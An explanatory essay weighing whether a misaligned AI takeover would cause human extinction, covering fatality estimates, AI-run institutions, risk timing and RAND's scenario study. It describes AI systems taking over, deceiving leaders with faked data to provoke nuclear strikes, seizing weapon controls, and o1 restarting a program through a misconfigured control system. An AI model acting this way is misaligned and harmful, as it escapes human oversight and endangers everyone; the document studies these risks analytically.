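An AI could also kill everyone without trying to. AISafety.info compares a superintelligence in control of industry to a technological civilisation that doubles in size much faster than ours. A nuclear explosion destroys only what is within its blast radius, and a pandemic slows as people become immune, but industrial growth could continue until it ran short of matter and energy. Long before then, it could make the Earth too hot or too cold for people.

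A rough calculation shows how quickly this could happen. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After 13 doublings, which would take 13 years if the economy doubled every year, industry would use more power than the Earth absorbs from the sun, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. If the power came from nuclear fusion, or from sunlight collected in space and beamed down, this heat would be added to what the planet receives today, and somewhere like New Zealand would be no safer than anywhere else.

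Soares gives two other examples. The AI could use the energy in plants and animals to launch space probes slightly sooner, and so reach a few more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. He estimates from memory that burning every living thing on a square metre of land would yield about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a day. The AI might also surround the Sun with energy collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would cause the Earth to freeze.

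Some people reply that an AI would get its resources from space, since the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system. Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, though he agrees that the Earth is tiny. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, which an AI would give up if it left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would still need a reason to pay. Soares points out that the AI could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, as long as it got more energy from the Earth than it spent on extracting it.

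People on both sides largely agree on how much sparing humanity would set an AI back. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by more like a month than a year, losing it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks the AI could keep growing at full speed until it could build shelters, then pause while it moved everyone into them. He expects that to take less than a year, and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth itself intact would take longer, but he still puts the delay at under three years. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would have any reason to accept even a small delay.

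The delay would matter more to an AI that was fighting others. If several AIs were racing for the same resources, one that lost a few days might lose most of its share, even though the delay would hardly affect the total. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that valued the near future far more than the distant future might also refuse to wait.

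An AI might also stop growing long before it threatened the planet. Yudkowsky doubts this because companies train AI to be persistent. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the program it was meant to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made the copy output the answer. He adds that if an AI did settle for one solar panel in the woods, its makers would call it a failure and build another AI. The o1 test is good evidence that training can produce AI that works around obstacles. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would keep seeking more energy, because a system can work very hard on a task and then stop. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work, but no experiment has shown this at anything like the scale he has in mind.

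### An AI that stays in control

A nuclear winter would end within about ten years, but the danger after an AI takeover might never pass, so even a small risk would eventually add up to a large one. If, for example, an AI had a 1% chance each century of wiping out the remaining people, perhaps because it found a use for their land, they would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000.

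The AI could also prevent recovery without killing anyone. The risk of a rival superintelligence, which Soares raises, gives the AI a reason to stop survivors from rebuilding laboratories and chip factories, but not from growing wheat. It could ignore a farming society for centuries and intervene when someone built a power station. Then *x* might be low, but *r*, the chance that survivors recover, would be close to zero. A society that could never industrialise would also remain exposed to asteroids and supervolcanoes. Rodriguez worries little about these only because she expects a fairly quick recovery.

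All this assumes that the AI's control would last. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence might decide the future for everyone, much as our species did when it developed technology before any other ape. He thought a sharp jump in AI ability was most likely, though he said he could not calculate the odds. If several AIs of similar strength emerged instead, perhaps none would keep control for long.

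An AI would also have to keep itself running. Its chips would wear out, and making new ones takes thousands of specialised suppliers. If its takeover wrecked those suppliers before robots could replace them, the AI might stop working within a few decades. Anyone still alive would then be in much the same position as the survivors of any other collapse.

### What a weaker AI could do

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* found that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of AI power, and the same is true of these routes to extinction. Each route depends on a misaligned AI that people fail to stop.

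| How people die out | What else must be true | If the AI is only slightly above human level |
|---|---|---|
| The AI hunts down survivors | It can reach every group, and has a reason to spend the effort | It has more reason to fear people but may be unable to find them all |
| Industrial growth ruins the planet | Robots can run the economy without people, and growth continues on a planetary scale | This does not hold at first, but could if the AI builds more capable successors |
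| The AI prevents recovery | It can maintain its own machines, holds off rivals and keeps its goals | It might hold power for a time, but people or other AIs could take it back |

An AI slightly better than any human expert could still be very dangerous, because its makers or the AI itself could run millions of copies that worked day and night. Together they might wage a war or speed up AI research. But they would have to wait for mines, factories and robots to be built, and they would need human workers until then. The argument that AI would cause human extinction is therefore much stronger if a slightly superhuman AI can quickly turn into a vastly superhuman one. If it can't, a takeover looks more like a terrible war, which some people would probably survive.

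### Why an AI might spare people

Since sparing humanity would use so little of an AI's resources, even very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on minor goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI might well care a little about the civilisation that had made it. An equally slight dislike of people would also matter, for the same reason.

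Yudkowsky agrees that a tiny amount of concern would be enough. But he thinks that giving an AI a little concern for people is basically the same problem as giving it complete concern, according to the *Transcript* of a follow-up session for the podcast *Bankless*. Soares thinks the first is almost as hard as the second. Greenblatt is more hopeful because people often respect the wishes of strangers even though nobody designed them to.

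Another of Greenblatt's readers argued that an AI that cared slightly about people might not make even a slight sacrifice for them. A billionth of everything the AI could eventually reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI that compared the Earth with a galaxy in the same way would take the galaxy, even if it preferred to have people around, all else being equal.

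Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, one that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources however rich it became. He said few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, even if they usually try to do whatever produces the most good overall. One critic thought this kind of concern was an accident of human psychology and unlikely in a superintelligence. Another estimated that, at what may be the physical limit for computers, the matter needed to keep one person alive for one second could do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in about three billion years. That estimate matters only if the AI wants as much computing as possible. Nobody knows whether an AI's concern would work like Greenblatt's fixed share or like the choice between peaches and apples.

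An AI's concern for humans could also take a form that people would not welcome. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans. But he points out that people who try to preserve nature might also change it, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI might likewise replace humanity with a version it preferred, which Soares would not count as survival. An AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people might protect all of them, but it would then have to preserve oceans and forests as well as build shelters, which would take far more resources.

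People might try to trade for their survival instead. The economic law of comparative advantage holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that a weaker party's work is worth more than the land and sunlight that party uses. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their owners sent many of them to slaughter because their work no longer paid for their hay.

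Someone else might reward an AI for sparing humans. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who valued humans, and it would then benefit from having kept some alive. A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as if they had made a deal. Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of AI somewhere else could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that treated humans kindly. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might then treat humans kindly too.

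Even if such buyers exist, they might not want what people want. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that aliens might prefer frozen specimens, or a zoo. A stored digital copy of humanity would suit the widest range of buyers, so the AI might scan everyone and keep the recordings. Greenblatt thinks at least some buyers would care what humans wanted. There is no evidence on any of this. Trade with aliens is a much weaker basis for hope than the possibility that training leaves an AI with some concern for people, because researchers can at least study how training shapes an AI's behaviour.

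### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimated the odds of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He counts a takeover as extinction if it causes the death of every human within 300 years. He guesses there is an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from its own concern or from trade, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. That makes it about 70% likely that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough to keep people alive. He then allows for a stronger motive, or for an AI that doesn't want rapid growth, which leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

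| Cause of death | Deaths short of extinction or including it | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | If growth does not cause extinction, 25% of people die on average | 5% |

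The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. If humanity does not go extinct, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. Together, these figures give an expected death toll of about half of humanity, or four billion people. This is an average across very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

His figure for *x* is therefore about 25%, given a takeover. That is far above the 3.9% that the tournament's experts implied for engineered pandemics, but far below the estimate of Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider it overwhelmingly likely that a superhuman AI would kill everyone.

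Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he became somewhat more pessimistic in the discussion that followed. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from roughly 25% to 35%, and gave a 25% chance of something like extinction, apparently from growth alone. He put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself to keep people alive at about 35%. He thought it 75% likely that trade would give an AI enough reason to do so, but only if the AI cared about such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

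The total depends heavily on the 85%. One reader of the notes accepted the general reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. That reader gave only 1% to concern left over from training, and most of the rest to deals with aliens. With those figures and the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning, extinction becomes the most likely result of a takeover. No experiment or historical record can yet show which figure is closer to the truth. Another reader wondered whether people knew enough to give a number at all. The estimates still help show where people disagree, but the 25% is much less reliable than an estimate of how long stored grain would last.

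### Collapse through many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually as well as through a single decisive event. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that only a single decisive event could be a true existential catastrophe. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock that it could once have withstood causes a permanent collapse. This would not require superintelligence. She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

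Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and trade has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. Small laboratories can design deadly germs with the help of AI. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Hospital and communication systems that depend on AI start to fail. Governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

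This sequence could plausibly end in a global collapse, but it doesn't by itself imply extinction. Kasirzadeh includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential in her definition of existential risk, so some people could survive the catastrophe she describes. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere.

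COVID-19 shows that trouble can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent or reach everyone. A failed power grid in Europe would not stop a village in the Solomon Islands from fishing. Unless the wars or engineered germs killed everyone, the survivors would face the same problems as Rodriguez's, with no AI in charge of the planet to hunt them or stop them rebuilding.

The accumulative hypothesis therefore mostly concerns *p*, the chance that a collapse happens. A gradual collapse could also raise *x* somewhat if the years of decline left countries with smaller food reserves, or lower *r* if people lost practical skills. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think gradual collapse less plausible than a sudden takeover, and recommends computer simulations to test the idea. So far the hypothesis rests on a story and an analysis of how failures can spread, which don't establish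 how likely the collapse is or why nobody would ever recover from it.

### Survival without control

People could survive an AI takeover and still lose all influence over the future. An AI might ignore a few farming villages, keep everyone in comfortable shelters, or leave people the Earth and take the rest of the universe. Some of these people could be healthier and safer than anyone is today, but they could not remove the AI or stop it from changing how it treated them. Survivors of a nuclear war would be far poorer, but they could decide for themselves what to rebuild.

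It isn't always clear who would count as a survivor. An AI might scan people's brains and run the copies on a computer, which Greenblatt thinks could take far fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive. He counts this as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it after thinking it over. Copies that the AI stored but never ran would count as dead too. One of his readers expected many people, especially religious people, to find life as a copy in an alien zoo more frightening than death.

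The difference between survival and control matters more to some people than to others. Soares cares mostly about whether the distant future goes well, so for him an alien zoo is not much better than extinction. One of his critics answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic argued that telling people they will almost certainly die is misleading if the real claim is that humanity will lose the galaxies, and compared it to a climate activist saying that everyone will die soon if countries miss an emissions target. Soares replied that he does expect people to die, and thinks an AI is unlikely to merely confine them to the solar system.

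Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about the death toll should have little effect on what people do now, because a takeover would be a disaster even if most people lived. That is reasonable for someone trying to prevent a takeover, but someone deciding whether to build a refuge also needs to know how people would die. A remote shelter with ten years of food could save people from an AI's virus if the AI then left them alone, but it would be useless if the AI's factories overheated the planet.

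## The argument that general AI could preserve and rebuild civilisation

A computer program doesn't eat, fall ill or grow old, and a machine can copy it exactly. If an AI's goal were human survival, these qualities could help it carry a civilisation's knowledge through a disaster that killed almost everyone who had that knowledge. The same qualities are reasons to fear an AI whose goal is to eliminate people.

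Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how this could work. They assume an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument doesn't need superintelligence. They conclude that an institution run by such AIs could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They claim only that people could build such an institution.

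### How an AI could outlast a disaster

Computers store everything as ones and zeros, and a hardware fault occasionally flips a digit. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the majority value. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Engineers also have codes that need much less extra storage.

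A running program needs protection too, because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. The institution could run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines would have to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would double it.

Survivors who copied books by hand for a thousand years would add mistakes with each copy, and the books would not cover questions their writers did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral problems created by new technology. A stored mind could respond to new questions. A repair manual, for example, lists common faults, but an AI could ask what noise a broken pump was making and suggest what to check next.

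Majority voting inside one computer can't protect the institution if a meteorite destroys that computer. The institution would therefore keep everything it needed at many sites and rebuild any site it lost. Suppose it has ten sites, and local accidents have a 10% chance of destroying each one in any century. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The table extends this invented example over longer periods.

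| | Chance of losing everything within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces lost sites | 1.4% | 99.97% | Practically certain |
| The institution replaces lost sites every century | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| As above, but each century also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that destroys every site | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

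Repair matters a great deal because without it, an archive will eventually disappear, even if it starts with ten copies. But neither repair nor extra sites would help against an event that destroyed every site. The 1 in 10,000 in the last row is Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from natural disasters this century, which Finnveden and colleagues quote. To last a million years, the institution would have to be much less vulnerable to such disasters than humanity is.

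They think the institution would be resilient to natural threats. Germs don't infect machines. Computer viruses do, but error correction would nearly eliminate the kind of copying errors that let biological viruses evolve, so the institution would mostly have to worry about viruses written on purpose. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by dimming the sun, but an AI could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. A large enough asteroid would melt the Earth's surface, but even the one that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did its worldwide damage mainly through its effects on the atmosphere.

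Machines have weaknesses too. Copies of the same program share the same bugs, so one cyberattack might disable all of them, and Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how well the institution could defend itself against hackers. A severe solar storm could damage power grids on several continents. An AI with a nuclear reactor could keep running through a ten-year winter, but it could save the people around it from starvation only if it had stored food or could produce food without sunlight.

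Preserving an AI's goals is harder than preserving its data, because an AI has to learn new facts to act competently, and its goals might shift as it learns even if its hardware never makes an error. The institution could keep an unaltered copy of the original AI and start it afresh for important decisions. Several fresh copies could hear the evidence in different orders, discuss it and vote. AIs that did everyday work would need more experience, so the institution could reset them often and have less experienced copies check their work. If it was worried enough about change, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their claims about storage and outside threats, but less sure that people can give an AI the goals they intend or rule out every cause of drift.

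They also assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, with copies of everything it needs all over the Earth. If such an institution existed before a supervolcano erupted, it might prevent a collapse. But if a nuclear war broke out next year, the AI left behind would be files on machines that were losing power.

### What a restart would need

Those files would be of little use without power, working chips, someone or something to do physical work, and a way to make replacements.

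| Requirement | What a general AI could supply | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Designs for small power stations, and advice on repairing old ones | Panels or generators that work from the start, since it can't run without them |
| Chips | Careful use of the remaining stock, and designs for simpler chips | Chips salvaged from before the collapse |
| Labour | Planning, teaching and control of robots | Robots that already exist, or people willing to help |
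| Replacements | Methods of making parts, improved by trial and error | Mines, refineries, machine tools and factories, most of which would have stopped |

Chips are probably the hardest of these to replace, because of the long supply chain behind them. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the graphics processors that run AI last about five to seven years. One critic of this argument thinks that processors could last for decades if an AI kept them cool and free of dust, and that it could salvage hundreds of millions of them from data centres. The stock would still shrink. If half of the remaining chips failed every ten years, a million would fall to about 1,000 in a century and to about one in two centuries. Rodriguez's farming survivors would need about 240 years just to regain their numbers, so an AI would have to get new chips made long before then. The new chips could be crude.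 Today's factories are designed to make huge numbers of chips cheaply, but a restart could use slower equipment that is easier to build.

Chipmakers have also never written down much of what they know. The journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed this problem with Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from failing. The blogger dnhkng expects even a superintelligence to depend on human chipmakers for at least a decade, since it can’t extract such knowledge from experts who won’t cooperate.

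Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because automating them is profitable. She also thinks a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn from its mistakes. If she is right about the training, AI could preserve the skills that books leave out, which would be a stronger reason to expect a higher *r* than anything in a library. But companies would have to do the training before the collapse, and survivors would need a copy of the trained AI.

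Physical work is a larger obstacle for now. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. In Rodriguez's mildest case, only 10 to 100 million people are left after the fighting over supplies, and most of them would be busy finding or growing food. Robots could take over some of the work, but Lee points out that current ones have clumsy hands, wear out quickly and cost a lot to repair. Survivors would also have to be in the right places. If a factory needs ore from a mine in Chile, someone at that mine has to do whatever the robots can't.

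In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone for when AI could do all this alone. AI would reach it once an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra said she thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He bases his view partly on sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier but still haven't. Cotra thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

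AI can do a lot of useful work long before it is self-sufficient. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra compares it to farm machinery. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but the machines could not produce any harvest without farmers. Similarly, an AI that writes most of a company's software might be unable to keep a single power station running.

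An AI without good robots would need survivors as much as they needed it. Lee describes a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this will become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would accept it. Survivors of a collapse might well accept it if the AI could help them restart a hydroelectric dam. An open-weight model on a laptop could already offer a much weaker version of this help.

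### Risks that accumulate and risks taken once

AI could do more for human survival by preventing collapses than by helping people recover from them. Bostrom's version of this argument relies on a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows the longer people stay in a given state. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a certain size, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it. A step risk comes from moving from one state to another, and doesn't generally grow just because the move takes longer. The usual example is the risk of building superintelligence, which Ord calls a transition risk, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes.

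*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk on the day, but a patient who survives it can expect many more years of life. A superintelligence with the right goals could end or greatly reduce many of the dangers people face. It could counter new biological weapons, help governments avoid war, and warn them about the likely results of major decisions. Building it would then add a risk once, but lower *p*, the chance of a collapse, in every later century.

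The benefit would be greatest if other risks were high and rising. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes a common view that technology has increased existential risk and that humanity is now in a "time of perils", which will end in either safety or destruction. On this view, refusing to build AI would not make people safe, because nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would still threaten them.

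Suppose that all other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that building superintelligence carries a one-time 10% chance but then ends those dangers. Without superintelligence, the accumulated risk would pass 10% after about 105 years, so building it would be safer over any longer period. If it removed only half of the other risk, building it would be safer only over periods longer than about 210 years. If it protected people only from natural disasters, whose extinction risk Ord estimates at 1 in 10,000 per century, the period would have to be longer than about 105,000 years.

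The argument therefore depends mostly on how likely man-made catastrophes are to kill everyone. If nuclear wars and engineered pandemics had a combined chance of 1% a year, but only one in a hundred left no survivors, they would add 0.01% a year to extinction risk. Superintelligence would then take more than 1,000 years to make up for its 10% risk. Anyone persuaded by Rodriguez that people would survive an ordinary collapse has less reason to accept a dangerous AI as protection against one. The case is stronger for someone who thinks survivors would often fail to recover. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group, Bostrom himself judged in his 2014 book that the state risks of life before AI were low compared with the step risk from AI.

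People could also delay the transition to make it safer. If 20 years of research would halve the 10% risk from the transition, and other dangers over those years carried a risk of about 2%, waiting would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to about 93%. Bostrom cites a 2021 model in which people should keep waiting as long as each year of research raises the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than other dangers lower the chance of reaching it.

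Bostrom also calculates that building superintelligence immediately would raise the life expectancy of people now alive unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. The average person has about 40 years left, and he assumes that a superintelligence could end ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the threshold falls to 33%. Because the test measures only the life expectancy of people now alive, an AI with a 90% chance of killing everyone would pass the 97% threshold, even though it would be a terrible bet for the survival of the species.

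In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless calls the paper's support for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper expected people to quote its surgery comparison as a reason to hurry, even though the paper does not recommend any policy.

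### An AI that no longer needs people

To end man-made risks, a superintelligence would need a way to stop people from creating them. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI-run institution could afford to assign one AI to watch every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that roughly matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, and they expect the price to fall. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space.

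The same surveillance could stop people from removing a cruel institution. Error correction would preserve an order to imprison people as faithfully as an order to feed them, and a disaster would be unlikely to bring the institution down. Finnveden and colleagues say that locking in bad values could itself be an existential catastrophe. They suggest making an institution resistant to every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Later generations could then correct a mistake, but only if the original builders wanted to allow it.

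An AI that could rebuild civilisation without people could also survive killing them. In the discussion with Lee, Cotra says that AI seems to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone today would doom itself. An AI could first practise running power stations and making chips, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factories much more easily than one lying about its goals.

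This protection has limits. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might not care about its own survival, or might persuade skilled people to work for it until it could replace them. One reader complained that the argument ignored obvious ways for an AI to get around its problems. An AI could also become dangerous well before it could do without people entirely. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand workers, it might find enough people who were willing to help or could be forced to.

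Each improvement in robots and automated factories would make AI more useful after a collapse and give it less practical reason to keep people alive. Cotra uses "supremacy" on Planned Obsolescence for the point at which an industry would produce more without people. Chess has already reached this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer. If all of AI production reached it too, people's survival would depend on the AI's goals or on someone's ability to control it.

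### Humans as a backup

An AI might have a reason to keep people alive even if it didn't care about them. The essayist A. Nobody suggests that it might keep humans as caretakers in case its machines failed. A solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics over a wide area but leave people largely unharmed and able to repair the damage. A pandemic would harm people but leave machines intact. Because people and machines have different weaknesses, a system with both would be less likely to fail completely.

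The essay concedes that an AI would not need humans, since it could probably design a better backup, such as spare robots switched off in shielded vaults, which would need no food and could not rebel. People might also sabotage the machines they were supposed to protect. A. Nobody considers it possible but unlikely that humans would survive as caretakers, and expects an AI to keep as few of them as it could.

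If the AI kept only a small number of people, they would probably be poor caretakers. A few thousand people could switch on a spare generator, but they could not run mines and chip factories, and they might gradually lose any skills they rarely used. To rebuild after all the machines failed, the AI might need millions of people with practical experience of industry, who would be much harder to control. Humanity could still avoid extinction with only a few thousand people, because that is more than the minimum viable population. But in the scenario A. Nobody describes, the AI would decide how many children they had and raise them to want no other life, so humanity would survive without recovering.

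### A second chance at building general AI

If a nuclear war or pandemic caused a collapse before anyone built general AI, the collapse would stop AI research for decades or centuries. Some people see this as a possible second chance. Survivors' descendants would one day face the same problem, but they might have had much longer to think about it.

A later civilisation would do better with AI only if humanity survived and recovered, and if its attempt was safer than ours. Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that the collapse has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors and that survivors have a 10% chance of failing to rebuild. The chance of a second attempt is then 99% × 90%, or about 89%. If today's attempt has a 30% chance of going well, the later one would need a 34% chance to make up for the risk of never happening. If today's chance is 80%, the later one would need 90%. If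 today's chance is above 89%, even certain success later would not be enough. Only someone quite pessimistic about AI should therefore see much advantage in a second chance, and this calculation ignores the billions of people who would die in the collapse.

The second attempt also might not be safer. The survivors' descendants might rebuild more slowly and cautiously, remembering what technology can do. Or they might live in rival states that had fought over scarce resources for centuries. They would know that general AI was probably possible, and might find old research papers or AI models that helped them build it quickly. Even a catastrophe that didn't cause a collapse could make things worse, for example by bringing to power a totalitarian government that then gave AI its own values.

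One proposal for improving these odds is to preserve research on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. Volunteers would distribute backup kits around the world and receive small grants for storing them safely. Paper could last more than 500 years in good conditions, and people could read it without a machine. Glass storage from Microsoft's Project Silica could last more than 10,000 years, but survivors would need advanced equipment to read it. CDs might last about 50 years and would help researchers only while they still had working computers.

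The proposal also includes havens where alignment researchers could continue their work. Organisers would buy land before a catastrophe, stock it with supplies, and recruit people who could farm or fish. If the havens produced surplus food, the researchers could spend much of their time on theory. Without new chips, nobody could build a more capable AI, so safety research might overtake AI capabilities.

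The proposal is a sketch, based on what its author calls a shallow look at the question. Preserving papers would be cheap, and useful even if the havens failed. Keeping the research going would be much harder. Alignment researchers learn a lot from experiments on working AI systems, which a haven could run only until its computers broke. After that, each generation would have to teach the next to solve problems in a technology that none of them had used. They might preserve some mathematics this way, but they would have trouble telling which of their other ideas were wrong.

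An AI could also cause a collapse but leave some people alive and then stop working. The survivors would have a second chance, and they would at least know that the danger from AI was real.

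## Scenario studies of whether AI could kill everyone

An AI that caused a collapse and then stopped working could not hunt for survivors. To cause extinction, it would have to kill everyone before it failed or keep itself running without human help. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined how an AI might do this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. RAND is an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear war.

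The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They then examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call existential dangers. They did not analyse speculative technologies such as the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's early scenario.

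Because of the word "conclusively", the hypothesis stood if the team could not decide whether a scenario would kill everyone, even though the danger might be real. The team also gave no probabilities, since they doubted that forecasts of extinction help policymakers, so the study offers no value for *x*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls the work a war game, but Vermeer says a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician worked out the scenarios themselves.

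| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way | There are too few warheads for such a scattered population |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would avoid infection |
| Deliberate warming | Yes, in principle | Someone would have to make heat-trapping gases on a huge scale without being stopped |

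### Nuclear war

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The RAND team considered three ways AI could lead to their use. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI could deceive leaders with messages that gradually convinced them a strike was necessary, or with faked technical data. It could also break into the control systems through computer networks if safeguards had weakened by then.

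The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Even if an AI launched every warhead, there would be too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Vermeer adds that explosions over the most flammable places would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a smaller event might still kill every human.

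The famine models are better evidence, since enough food remains in them for more than a billion people. But their largest war involves 4,400 weapons, just over a third as many as in RAND's worst case. The extra warheads would probably add less smoke than the first few thousand, because the most flammable cities would already have burned. Survival therefore still looks likely, but less certain than it would from the models alone.

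The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that RAND's full report treats deception of leaders and unauthorised control of weapons as serious risks. AI could therefore raise *p*, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, even if it did not affect whether anyone survived one.

### Disease and isolated communities

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's more than eight billion people would leave over 800,000 survivors, about as many as in Rodriguez's most severe case. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

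A disease can kill only the people it infects. If it infects a share *i* of humanity and kills a share *f* of those infected, the share left alive is 1 − *i* × *f*. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 people alive. One that killed everyone it infected but failed to infect 1% of humanity would leave 80 million.

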